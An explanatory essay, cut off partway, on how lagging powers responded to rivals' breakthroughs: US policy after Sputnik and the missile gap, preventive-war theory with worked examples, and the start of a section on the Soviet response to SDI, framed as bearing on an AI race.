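# How lagging powers responded to rivals' breakthrough technologies: Sputnik, the Strategic Defense Initiative and the chip export controls

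## What a lagging power can do about a rival's breakthrough

A lagging power is a state that is behind a rival in a particular technology, or believes it is, whatever its overall strength. Lagging powers have sometimes gone to war before the gap could widen, but more often they have bought weapons, looked for cheap ways round the rival's invention, or bargained. Among nuclear-armed powers, the United States was in this position in 1957, the Soviet Union in 1983 and China in 2022, and none of them attacked. Their responses, and the reasons for them, bear on how a state might react if a rival took a long lead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

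On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Americans had reason to think that such rockets would soon be able to carry Soviet nuclear warheads to their cities. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Soviet leaders had to consider whether these defences, if they ever worked, would take away their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. In October 2022 the US government restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, which limited China's access to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems.

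What a lagging power could do depended on what its rival had done and on their relative strength. Sputnik and SDI were new capabilities that a rival had or promised, whereas the chip controls deny China the inputs to a capability it wants to build for itself. A bomber could hit a missile site or a laboratory, but an export rule has no equivalent physical target. The United States in 1957 was behind in one field and ahead in most others, with the larger economy and the stronger nuclear force. The Soviet Union in 1983 had a nuclear arsenal to match its rival's but a much smaller economy, and China in 2022 had an enormous industrial base but far fewer warheads than the United States.

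### The possible responses

Six kinds of response come up in the three cases:

- Attack: using force to destroy or delay the rival's technology, anywhere from a strike on a few sites to a full war.
- Racing: spending more to match or overtake the rival in the same technology.
- Countermeasures: building a different, usually cheaper, system that reduces what the rival's technology can achieve. Decoys that confuse a missile defence are an example.
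- Indigenization: replacing foreign technology with domestic products, which is only an issue for a state that has been relying on foreign suppliers.
- Counter-coercion: withholding something the rival needs in order to make it relent.
- Negotiation: offering the rival limits or concessions in exchange for limits or concessions on its side.

Governments usually combine several of these options. According to an essay on Bismarck in Military Strategy Magazine, declining states have in most cases responded to a rising rival by arming, such as by buying weapons or conscripting more soldiers.

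Sabotage is hard to classify. Levy, in *Preventive War*, a 2011 survey of the research, lists covert action among the alternatives to war. But *Striking First*, a 2006 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, counts the 1990 assassination of Gerald Bull, who was developing a "supergun" for Iraq, as a small attack. RAND's classification seems better here, since the victim of sabotage may well respond as it would to any other attack.

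### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state attacks preemptively when it believes that the enemy is about to strike and sees an advantage in striking first. It attacks preventively when it expects the balance of power to worsen and would rather fight now than later. Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in 1967 is the standard example of preemption and, according to *Striking First*, arguably the only unambiguous one in a century. Israel's bombing of the Iraqi nuclear reactor at Osirak in 1981 was preventive. So was the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, although the US government called it preemption.

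International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence and usually rejects preventive ones. Preemption requires a government to judge whether the enemy has decided to attack, while prevention requires it to forecast what the enemy will be able to do years from now. A satellite, a research programme and an export rule are not signs of an imminent strike, so attacking in response to any of them would have been preventive.

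Scholars disagree about how broadly to define preventive war. The RAND study limits it to states that fear being attacked later. Levy requires only that a state use force to prevent an adverse shift in military power. This definition suits cases about technology better, because a government can fear a rival's lead without expecting an attack.

Great powers have fought preventive wars against each other fairly often, but not recently. *Striking First* lists eight since 1792, the last in 1941, before any state had nuclear weapons. The United States later considered attacking the Soviet nuclear programme, between 1945 and 1955, and the Chinese one, in 1963 and 1964, but settled for deterrence both times.

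Weakness also discourages preventive war. Levy observes that states rarely choose it against a stronger adversary that is pulling further ahead, because they are unlikely to win. On that ground alone, we would expect restraint from the Soviet Union in 1983 and from China in 2022. His exception is Japan in 1941, an uncomfortable precedent for the chip controls because Japan was being cut off from resources it badly needed. It is debatable whether Pearl Harbor was preventive. *Striking First* includes it in the list of eight but elsewhere classes it separately as opportunistic, because Japan wanted to keep the American fleet from interfering with its conquest of Southeast Asia.

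### The commitment problem

It is surprisingly hard to explain why a rational government would choose preventive war. War destroys things, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect $30 from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The political scientist James Fearon, whose example this adapts, argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states may still miss such a bargain for two reasons. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and so miscalculate, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain. Fearon calls this lack of trust a commitment problem, and it can arise even when both sides know everything about each other.

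A hypothetical example shows how a shift in power can lead to war. Two states divide 100 units of benefit every year. A war would permanently destroy 20 of those units, and the winner would take the other 80 each year. The declining state would win today with probability 0.7, so war is worth an average of 56 a year to it and 24 to the rising state. Both would do better with a permanent split of 65 to 35. But next year the odds will reverse. The rising state will then be able to get 56 by fighting and will refuse to accept less, which leaves the declining state with at most 44. The rising state can promise today, perhaps sincerely, to stay content with 35, but no court or police force can enforce that promise. The most it can offer is all 100 units this year, while it is still weak. If the declining state cares enough about later years, it will fight now for an average of 56 a year rather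 than take that offer and get at most 44 a year afterward.

If the declining state's chance of winning were going to slip only from 0.7 to 0.6, the rising state could later demand no more than 32. The declining state would keep 68 and have no reason to attack. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general rule. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. When states give the future nearly as much weight as the present, the declining state prefers to attack if

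Δ(1 − d) > d.

In the example, the left side is 0.32 for the reversal of the odds and 0.08 for the small slip, while the right side is 0.2. If war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, the condition can never hold, because no probability can rise by more than 1. For states with large nuclear arsenals, this is already a strong reason not to attack.

How large a shift in power must be to justify war depends on how the model treats the cost of war. In Fearon's version, each state pays a single fixed cost, which becomes trivial to a state that looks far enough ahead, so even a modest shift can justify war. Powell's version requires a large shift because war causes lasting destruction. His is probably the better guide to nuclear war, whose damage would last more than a year.

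The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. When power shifts slowly, the stronger state loses little in any one year, and the rising state can make up for each loss with concessions. When power shifts fast, the stronger state can lose more than the rising state is able to offer. Levy adds that a fast shift also leaves less time to arm, find allies or reach an accommodation.

In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it expects an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried that a more powerful Russia would press its interests in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary, and they could not have believed a Russian promise of restraint. One possible remedy is for the rising state to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, which is how Fearon interprets the old European practice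 of territorial "compensation". A limit on a technology would serve the same purpose if the other side could verify it.

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. If the loser can rebuild, the same fear may return. Fearon himself doubts that preventive logic alone produced the war of 1914, and Levy cannot think of any war for which the preventive motive was sufficient. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, nonetheless applies the theory to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state gets there. The essay calls such a war pre-emptive, but in the terms above it would be preventive.

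Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power, because a state may come to prefer one war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. He cites a 1953 letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles from President Dwight Eisenhower, who was still in office when Sputnik was launched. Eisenhower seems to have believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he feared that the endless expense would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether Americans would then have a duty to future generations to start the war at the best available moment.

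### When an attack would pay

A rough inequality can put these considerations side by side. It does not come from any of the sources above and is only meant for comparing the cases.

Let L be the loss that the lagging power will suffer from the rival's technology if it does nothing. An attack would avert a share q of that loss, and the best peaceful response would avert a share m. The attack costs K and the peaceful response costs M. Attacking also adds r to the chance of nuclear retaliation, which would cost N. The whole bill for attacking is therefore K + rN + (1 − q)L, and the bill for responding peacefully is M + (1 − m)L. Attack is the cheaper of the two when

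(q − m)L > K + rN − M.

Much of what Levy says about preventive strikes can be put in these terms. If the rival can rebuild within a few years, q is low. Allies, armaments and economic renewal raise m, while K and r reflect the rival's capacity to hit back. On r, *Striking First* says that an attacker would need to be able to destroy all of a nuclear-armed state's nuclear weapons, except in the most desperate circumstances.

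Suppose an attack would avert half of the loss and a peaceful response four-fifths of it, so that q = 0.5 and m = 0.8. The left side is then negative, so no loss is large enough to justify an attack that costs more than the peaceful response. A larger loss only strengthens the case for the peaceful response.

Now suppose that the peaceful response hardly works, with m = 0.1, and let K = 10, M = 5, r = 0.1 and N = 500. The right side comes to 10 + 50 − 5 = 55 and the left side to 0.4L, so attack pays only if L exceeds 137.5. Changing one number at a time moves the threshold a long way:

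| Change | Attack pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 137.5 |
| Retaliation very unlikely (r = 0.01) | 25 |
| Retaliation certain (r = 1) | 1,262.5 |
| More thorough attack (q = 0.9) | 68.75 |
| Better peaceful response (m = 0.4) | 550 |

If retaliation is certain, the rival's technology would have to threaten a loss more than two and a half times as bad as the nuclear retaliation. Even a partly effective peaceful response can change the answer, since raising m from 0.1 to 0.4 quadruples the threshold while still leaving most of the loss in place.

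The inequality leaves out misperception. Its terms are the real quantities, but leaders act on their estimates of them. German leaders in 1914 overestimated how fast Russia was developing, according to *Striking First*. Ten years earlier, the Russian government had refused to compromise with Japan because it did not think Japan would dare attack. The Japanese had a much better picture of the balance of forces, but as Fearon explains, they could not share it without revealing how they meant to win.

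Domestic politics can make preventive war more or less likely. Powell shows that a ruling faction may prefer a war that leaves the country as a whole worse off, if victory would improve its chances of staying in power. Levy points out that elected leaders also have a motive to put war off, since they answer for a war that goes badly now, while the harm from waiting may fall on their successors. Levy also cites psychological research suggesting that people take greater risks when every option looks like a loss, which would make preventive war more tempting than simply adding up the expected harm would suggest.

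The last omission is the value of delay. Using the second set of numbers again, suppose that the rival's technology will cause a loss of 300 if it works but has only an even chance of working. The expected loss is 150, a little above the threshold, and attacking at once beats the peaceful response by 5. If the lagging power can instead wait a year, find out whether the technology works, and attack only if it does, its expected advantage over the peaceful response is half of 65, or 32.5, before subtracting any losses from waiting. This gives some support to Bismarck's remark, which Levy quotes, that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death." Waiting is worth this much only if the attack would be no harder a year later. If the rival can use the year to disperse its facilities or improve its ability to retaliate, q falls and r rises, and the better information may arrive too late to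 use.

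## The United States after Sputnik, 1957–1961

Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and did little more than circle the Earth and transmit a radio signal. Americans were worried about the rocket that had launched it. The Soviet Union had announced a successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957, but some American statesmen had not believed it, as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later complained. They could hardly doubt a satellite that anyone with a suitable receiver could hear. On 3 November, the Soviet Union launched a second Sputnik, which weighed 1,121 pounds. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a 2024 book on Eisenhower's presidency, lifting it took enough thrust to send an ICBM 5,000 miles.

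The rocket did not yet give the Soviet Union a missile force. Soviet engineers needed so much thrust partly because they could not yet make lightweight alloys or small instruments. Their nuclear warheads did not yet fit inside the nose cone, and their guidance systems were too poor to hit a target reliably. The rocket, which American intelligence called the SS-6, was also an awkward weapon because its very cold liquid fuel could not stay in the tanks for long and it needed enormous launch facilities. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection of essays and declassified documents, reports that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location. The US government knew very little of this in October 1957.

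### Public alarm and private calm

Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Secretary of the Air Force, called the launch further proof of communist superiority in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's budget cuts. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the Russians had "the ultimate weapon". In January 1958 Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, told his party that whoever won the race for outer space would have total control over the Earth.

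It is less clear how many ordinary Americans felt this way. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, the historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most did not panic and that politicians and journalists manufactured much of the crisis. Some of them sincerely feared for the country, while others saw a chance to damage Eisenhower. A survey from the time supports him. Although 95 percent of respondents had heard of Sputnik, 40 percent had dismissed it without serious thought, and four in five believed either that their country was not behind or that it would soon close the gap. Eisenhower's approval rating fell from 79 percent in January 1957 to 57 percent in November, but the economy was struggling and he had just sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school desegregation. The survey concluded that Sputnik had not lowered his popularity any further.

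On 9 October Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Privately, he had a reason to welcome it. Since 1956 he had been sending U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union, although he admitted that he would consider a Soviet flight over the United States an act of war. Satellites could take the same photographs without entering Soviet airspace, as long as other governments accepted that any country's satellites could pass over their territory. Sputnik passed over many countries and nobody protested. On 8 October Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, said that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", by establishing the freedom of international space, according to a history of the early space age published by NASA. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite.

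Quarles also told him that the Army could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier. In September 1956 an Army Jupiter-C rocket had climbed to 682 miles, high enough to release one. The Soviet Union launched first partly because the administration had not tried to beat it. The administration had given the job to Vanguard, an entirely new rocket from the Naval Research Laboratory, because it wanted a scientific project that could share its data openly and would not interfere with the missile programmes.

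Eisenhower admitted to reporters that he wished the country were "further ahead and knew more" about missiles. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, advised him to reveal his best evidence, that the United States could photograph the Soviet Union from high altitude, but Eisenhower would not risk the U-2 programme.

### The Gaither report

In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, the government had asked a panel of outside experts to assess a proposal to spend $40 billion on shelters against nuclear attack. H. Rowan Gaither chaired the panel until he fell ill in September, when the industrialist Robert Sprague took over. More than ninety people took part, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the panel's work. They broadened the study to ask whether the country could still deter an attack. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age;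 Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986), Sprague traced this change to a RAND study.

The RAND study, directed by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, examined the vulnerability of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force. Wohlstetter argued that a country with the larger force can still lack a second-strike capability if an attack would destroy its bombers on the ground. The Gaither panel warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to make SAC "almost completely vulnerable" under existing programmes. It also expected Soviet military spending to reach twice the American level by the end of the 1960s if trends continued.

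The panel recommended cutting SAC's reaction time, dispersing its aircraft and building blast shelters for them. It wanted 600 of the first ICBMs, Atlas and Titan, instead of the planned 80, and 240 of the intermediate-range missiles Thor and Jupiter instead of 60. It also wanted fallout shelters across the country and faster production of Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S* (Gwertzman, 1973), a New York Times article on the report's declassification, puts the cost at $19 billion for weapons and $25 billion for civil defence over five years, an average of $8.8 billion a year. The Pentagon was then preparing a budget of $38 billion, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), so the panel was asking for an increase of nearly a quarter.

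The panel presented its findings on 7 November to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's senior advisers on defence and foreign policy. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Eisenhower warned against both panic and complacency, and asked whether the panel meant to bring back the economic controls he had abolished on taking office. He said that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of the effect on its people, but that his own government could not. He had written to a financier that turning the country into anything like a "garrison state" would weaken the way of life that the weapons were supposed to protect.

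John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, attacked the shelter programme on different grounds. If Americans protected themselves from fallout and the British and French could not, he said, the United States could write off its European allies. John McCloy, an adviser to the panel, also had reservations about shelters. But there was little disagreement on the central point, that the country must preserve its ability to retaliate. Dulles emphatically agreed, and McCloy said that if the Strategic Air Command was vulnerable, it must be made invulnerable.

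The government accepted only some of the panel's proposals. The Air Force dispersed its bombers and began keeping some of them in the air. It resisted building hardened shelters for them, officially because these might cost $10 billion or more. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, suspects that the Air Force also worried about its budget, since well-protected bombers would have weakened the case for dispersal and airborne alert. Eisenhower did not adopt the $25 billion civil defence programme, and in January 1958 the National Security Council asked for further reports on fallout shelters. The government did not accept the missile target either. According to the council's minutes, James Killian, the president's new science adviser, compared the 600 ICBMs that the panel wanted by mid-1963 with the 130 that the Defense Department planned.

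The historian David Snead has criticised the panel for failing to consider how likely Soviet leaders were to risk an attack. It planned for what they might be able to do. Allen Dulles, in a *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence* (1957), wrote that, with some exceptions, the report contained no significant statement about Soviet capabilities that he had not already made to the Senate, so the panel's warning was only as reliable as the official intelligence. The report's conclusions leaked to the press within weeks, and the Washington Post reported that it portrayed the country as facing the gravest danger in its history.

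### What the government bought

Defence spending rose by about $2 billion, or about 5 percent of the planned budget, as a result of Sputnik, the Gaither report and Democratic criticism, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time*. Eisenhower thought even this increase unnecessary, but the Gaither panel had wanted $3 billion to $5 billion a year for its most urgent measures alone. Many of the programmes that Americans now associate with Sputnik had begun before its launch.

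| Field | Before Sputnik | After Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Atlas, Titan, Thor, Jupiter and Polaris in development | Faster development and larger orders; first ICBM unit in 1959 |
| Scientific satellites | Vanguard, due to launch in 1958 | Army told to prepare a launch; Explorer in orbit within four months |
| Reconnaissance satellites | Air Force project under way | Eisenhower approves the CIA's Corona in February 1958 |
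| Military research | Army, Navy and Air Force run rival space projects | Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), early 1958 |
| Civilian space | An aeronautics committee founded in 1915 | NASA, created by a law signed on 29 July 1958 |
| Education | Officials discussing aid for science and mathematics | National Defense Education Act, 2 September 1958 |
| The Moon | No commitment to send people | Kennedy proposes a landing in May 1961 |

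Missile spending had already grown from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957. Wernher von Braun, the German rocket designer who now worked for the US Army, blamed the Soviet lead on the years from 1945 to 1951, when the United States had no significant ballistic missile programme. More money in 1957 could not make up for the lost time. Eisenhower was also wary of ordering too many of the first missiles because he knew that better ones were coming. Atlas, Titan, Thor and Jupiter all used liquid fuel, which crews had to load just before launch, while solid-fuel missiles such as Polaris and the Air Force's Minuteman could be kept ready to fire. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960 with sixteen missiles. It addressed the Gaither panel's fear better than a large stock of Atlases would have, because the Soviet Union had little chance of finding it.

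#### The missiles in Europe

Thor and Jupiter could not reach the Soviet Union from American soil, so the government looked for bases in Europe. In the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Governor Adams' Office, White House* (1957), dated 27 November, John Foster Dulles suggested that one or two squadrons ready for the European continent by the end of 1959 would be enough, in addition to the missiles already promised to Britain. Thors went to Britain, and Jupiters to Italy and Turkey.

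The Jupiter missiles in Turkey, a stopgap meant to reassure allies, became an unexpected liability. They were slow to fuel and exposed to attack, which made them more useful for striking first than for retaliating. By the time they were operational, the United States had begun to deploy better missiles at sea and at home. In 1962 Khrushchev placed Soviet missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much the Jupiters influenced that decision, but he used the Jupiters as a bargaining point in the crisis that followed. President John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them from Turkey, and they were gone by April 1963.

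#### Space and education

On 8 October 1957 Eisenhower asked his defence secretary to have the Army prepare a satellite launch, but according to NASA the order took another month to reach the Army's rocket centre. The Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of the press on 6 December. The Army's Jupiter-C put Explorer into orbit on the night of 31 January 1958. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched thirty-one satellites.

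Eisenhower at first wanted to leave all space activity with the Defense Department, since its main use for some years would be military. When a senator suggested sending a probe to the Moon, Eisenhower answered that he would "rather have a good Redstone", the Army's standard rocket. Killian and the other science advisers persuaded him that a civilian agency should handle nonmilitary space work, and they built NASA out of the existing aeronautics committee. ARPA took charge of the military projects, an arrangement meant to stop the services from competing.

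Later setbacks prompted the Moon programme. On 25 May 1961, Kennedy proposed a crewed landing, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space and five weeks after the American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy already had an agency that could attempt the landing, because the United States had created NASA in response to Sputnik, but Eisenhower had shown little interest in sending people to the Moon.

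The education law also had mixed origins. Southern resistance to desegregation had made it almost impossible to pass federal funding for school buildings, so the administration had decided before Sputnik to concentrate on science and mathematics teaching. Sputnik made that easy to justify as a defence measure. The administration proposed to spend $1.6 billion over four years, including ten thousand scholarships a year. The House of Representatives replaced the scholarships with loans, which Eisenhower preferred.

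### How the missile gap opened and closed

The "missile gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. In November 1957 the National Intelligence Estimate projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States expected to have 65 Atlas missiles in 1961. Kaplan found no solid evidence for the figure of 500, which analysts had carried over from an earlier scare about bombers.

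In July 1955 American attachés at a Moscow air display had counted 28 of the new Bison bombers flying past. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, that the factory worked two shifts and that the Soviet Union would soon build a second factory. They also assumed that it wanted to attack a long list of American targets, for which it would need about 500 bombers. CIA economists then studied the numbers painted on the bombers' tails and found that the last digits ran only from 0 to 4. The factory was evidently making planes in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. The economists won the argument soon after Sputnik. The Air Force then replaced the 500 bombers in its forecast with 500 missiles, without asking whether the Soviet Union wanted so large a force.

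By August 1958 the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made Atlas, told Allen Dulles that the CIA must be missing tests. In his company's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so a country about to deploy hundreds must have carried out more than six. But the low count could also mean that the forecast of hundreds of missiles was wrong, and Dulles's staff gradually came to accept this. A panel of missile experts that met in August 1959 had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by then. There had been 25, and the panel decided that the programme was "deliberate".

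The new estimates were lower, but analysts had also changed their method. They now tried to judge what Soviet leaders intended to build, rather than calculating what Soviet industry could produce. When Dulles explained this to two Senate committees in January 1960, the senators suspected him of changing the method to hide the gap. The intelligence services also disagreed. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, predicted the most Soviet ICBMs, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, predicted the fewest. The following table uses figures from Bird and Bird.

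| Forecast of deployed Soviet ICBMs | For mid-1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | between 50 and 200 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | about 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | about 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
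| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| Actual launchers, from later analysis | 4 | 91 |

The majority forecast of February 1960 put the Soviet missile force in mid-1961 at 35 to 50 times its actual size. Even the Army and Navy's forecast that August was too high by a factor of twelve. The Soviet government had decided to build very few SS-6 missiles and wait for the next generation. But it kept testing the SS-6, and almost all the analysts made the reasonable mistake of assuming that it would deploy the missile widely.

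To correct the mistake, the analysts had to show that the Soviet Union did not have a large missile force. Finding no missile sites in one region did not rule them out in regions that nobody had photographed, and some officers at SAC claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barns and monasteries. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that deploying 500 missiles on the forecast schedule would take up to half a million construction workers, and nobody could find any sign of them. This was indirect evidence against a large force, but only photographs of all the likely sites could settle the question.

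The U-2 supplied the first part of the answer. It found the Soviet test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan in August 1957, and analysts learned from its pictures what an ICBM launch site looked like. They also worked out that the missiles were too big to move far from a railway, which narrowed the search. But the flights never covered most of the possible sites, and Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because the Soviet Union was complaining and he hoped for an arms agreement. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended for good on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on his way to photograph suspected sites, including Plesetsk, where they were building a base for the SS-6.

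Corona succeeded three months later, on its fourteenth attempt. That flight returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The pictures were less sharp but covered far more ground, and over the next year analysts used them to rule out one suspected missile site after another. Some sites had no connection with missiles, and others were only in the early stages of construction. In May 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed. His report was not enough evidence by itself, but the photographs supported it.

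On 21 September 1961 a new National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet ICBM force at 10 to 25 launchers and said it would not grow much in the coming months. Even this estimate appears to have been too high. The United States was ahead in deployed ICBMs by 1961, and had probably been ahead since 1959.

### The argument over Eisenhower's restraint

Historians generally agree that Eisenhower was right to refuse a larger build-up. Robert Divine, whose verdict *Eisenhower for Our Time* treats as standard, calls the president's restraint fully justified but faults him for failing to convince Americans that they were safe. According to the NASA history, Eisenhower's greatest error was failing to see the psychological importance of the first satellite. Mieczkowski's evidence that most people never panicked weakens the case against him. If the public was fairly calm, Eisenhower had less need to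 reassure it than Divine supposes, and his real difficulty was with Congress and the press.

Eisenhower's judgment was right, but it went further than his information justified. *Eisenhower for Our Time* says he knew from U-2 photographs that the Soviet Union had made no preparations to deploy ICBMs, but in 1957 the photographs covered too little of the country to show that, and his own intelligence agencies were predicting 500 missiles. He did have good reason for doubt. When Democrats began to talk of a missile gap in 1958, he sent his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the bomber estimate had depended on a string of false assumptions, including the second factory. After that, Eisenhower felt secure in resisting the missile estimate.

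Eisenhower's critics did not have this information. Symington knew nothing of the U-2, and RAND had to rely on Air Force figures. To be cautious, RAND's strategists also tested their conclusions on the assumption that the Soviet Union would attack with only 150 or 250 missiles. They did not know that Army and Navy analysts expected 50. Eisenhower's secrecy protected the U-2, but it also let belief in the missile gap survive into the election of 1960, when Kennedy used it against Vice President Richard Nixon. Eisenhower may have had no better choice, because revealing the flights would probably have ended them, and nothing could replace them until Corona worked.

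### Preventive war: from the Soviet bomb to the Gaither panel

In 1957 the United States still had a much stronger nuclear force than the Soviet Union, but the Gaither panel expected American bombers to become critically vulnerable within about two years. If the panel was right, the United States was in a better position to fight a war in 1957 than it would be later. In Powell's theory, a large, fast shift in power like this makes preventive war tempting. American officials had been debating preventive war since August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

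NSC 68, a strategy paper that reached President Harry Truman in April 1950, predicted that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to do the United States grave damage in a surprise attack. The paper considered starting a war and rejected the idea. It argued that American bombing would probably not force the Soviet government to surrender, that Soviet armies would probably overrun much of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It recommended a rapid military build-up instead, while leaving room for a preemptive strike if a Soviet attack was already on its way.

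Some officials continued to argue for preventive war. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme revived the question under Eisenhower, who raised it himself in the 1953 letter to Dulles that Powell cites. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested considering whether to bring on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. That August Eisenhower told reporters that he would not even listen seriously to a proposal for preventive war. In January 1955 he approved NSC 5501, a statement of basic policy that ruled out both preventive war and acts intended to provoke one.

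Officials sometimes used "preventive war" for what scholars call preemption. The State Department's draft paper *Some Elements of a National Military Strategy* says that the United States would consider a "preventive war" only when convinced that an all-out Soviet attack was imminent.

The Gaither panel recommendations that the NSC sent to government departments for comment covered bombers, missiles, air defence, shelters, allies and intelligence, but not preventive war. If anyone revived the idea, the most likely occasion was a meeting of fifteen people in Eisenhower's office immediately after the panel's presentation on 7 November. According to a summary by James Lay, the NSC's executive secretary, which the State Department later published, Sprague revealed how few SAC bombers could have taken off in time on a recent day when the force was not on alert. He added that improved Soviet defences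 were making it harder for any that did take off to reach their targets, and used both points to argue for better protection and faster reactions. Dulles asked a question, Eisenhower thanked the visitors, and the meeting ended without further discussion.

Lay's summary does not mention preventive war. This is some evidence that nobody proposed it, but not proof, because Goodpaster wrote a separate record of the meeting and Dulles discussed the report with Eisenhower again that day. Sprague's information could have led someone to the idea, because bombers that would not survive an attack on the ground are more useful in a first strike. The evidence is clearer that Eisenhower had the panel's recommendations studied and approved measures to protect the force.

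Those measures were a large part of the reason not to attack. The panel's full weapons programme would have cost $19 billion over five years, but even a cheaper version could restore the American ability to retaliate, so the peaceful response would avert most of the loss. An attack would have been far more dangerous, because the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and bombers, and Sprague's second point meant that SAC could not be sure of destroying them all. The United States also had no need to act immediately. Eisenhower told an audience in Oklahoma City in November 1957 that it would be some time before either side's long-range missiles could match even a small fraction of the destructive power of the existing American bombers.

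John Foster Dulles doubted that losing the lead would harm the country as much as the panel feared. He reminded the NSC that the Soviet Union had taken over the most territory between 1945 and 1950, when the United States was more powerful than it had ever been in peacetime. Since then the Soviet Union had acquired a great nuclear force and made no appreciable gains. Dulles was arguing against spending too much on defence, but his point is equally an argument against preventive war, because if the nuclear balance had so little effect on Soviet gains, Americans had less reason to fear the peace that would follow once they lost their lead.

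## The Soviet Union and the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–1991

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars*, he conceded that they might not succeed before the end of the century. His opponents were calling the idea "Star Wars" by the next day. The programme had no formal name or organisation until 1984, and it was limited to research for years after that. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Yonas, later SDI's first chief scientist, describes the plan he helped write in the summer of 1983. It called for $25 billion of research over five years, after which the government would know enough to decide whether to deploy anything.

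An ICBM's flight lasts about half an hour, and SDI's planners wanted to attack it in successive layers. In the boost phase, the first few minutes, the engines are still burning. The missile is bright, fairly slow and still carrying all its warheads, so a single hit can destroy as many as ten. But it is also deep inside enemy territory, so the defender has to shoot from space or through it. The candidate weapons included chemical lasers on satellites, particle beams, powerful lasers on the ground and an x-ray laser driven by a nuclear explosion. In midcourse, which lasts about twenty minutes, the warheads coast through space, perhaps among decoys. In the last minute or two they fall back through the atmosphere, which slows the lighter decoys, and the defender has a final chance to hit the warheads with short-range interceptors on the ground.

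If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads and each of three defensive layers stopped 80 percent of those that reached it, 2,000 would get through the first layer, 400 the second and 80 the third. If each layer stopped only 60 percent, 640 would get through all three. Either number would destroy the United States as a functioning country. Soviet officials told their leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that the Americans wanted no more than 0.1 percent of the missiles to get through, which would require each of three layers to stop 90 percent. The calculation favours the defence because it treats the layers as independent, whereas losing a few important satellites might weaken all three at once.

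### Why Moscow saw a threat

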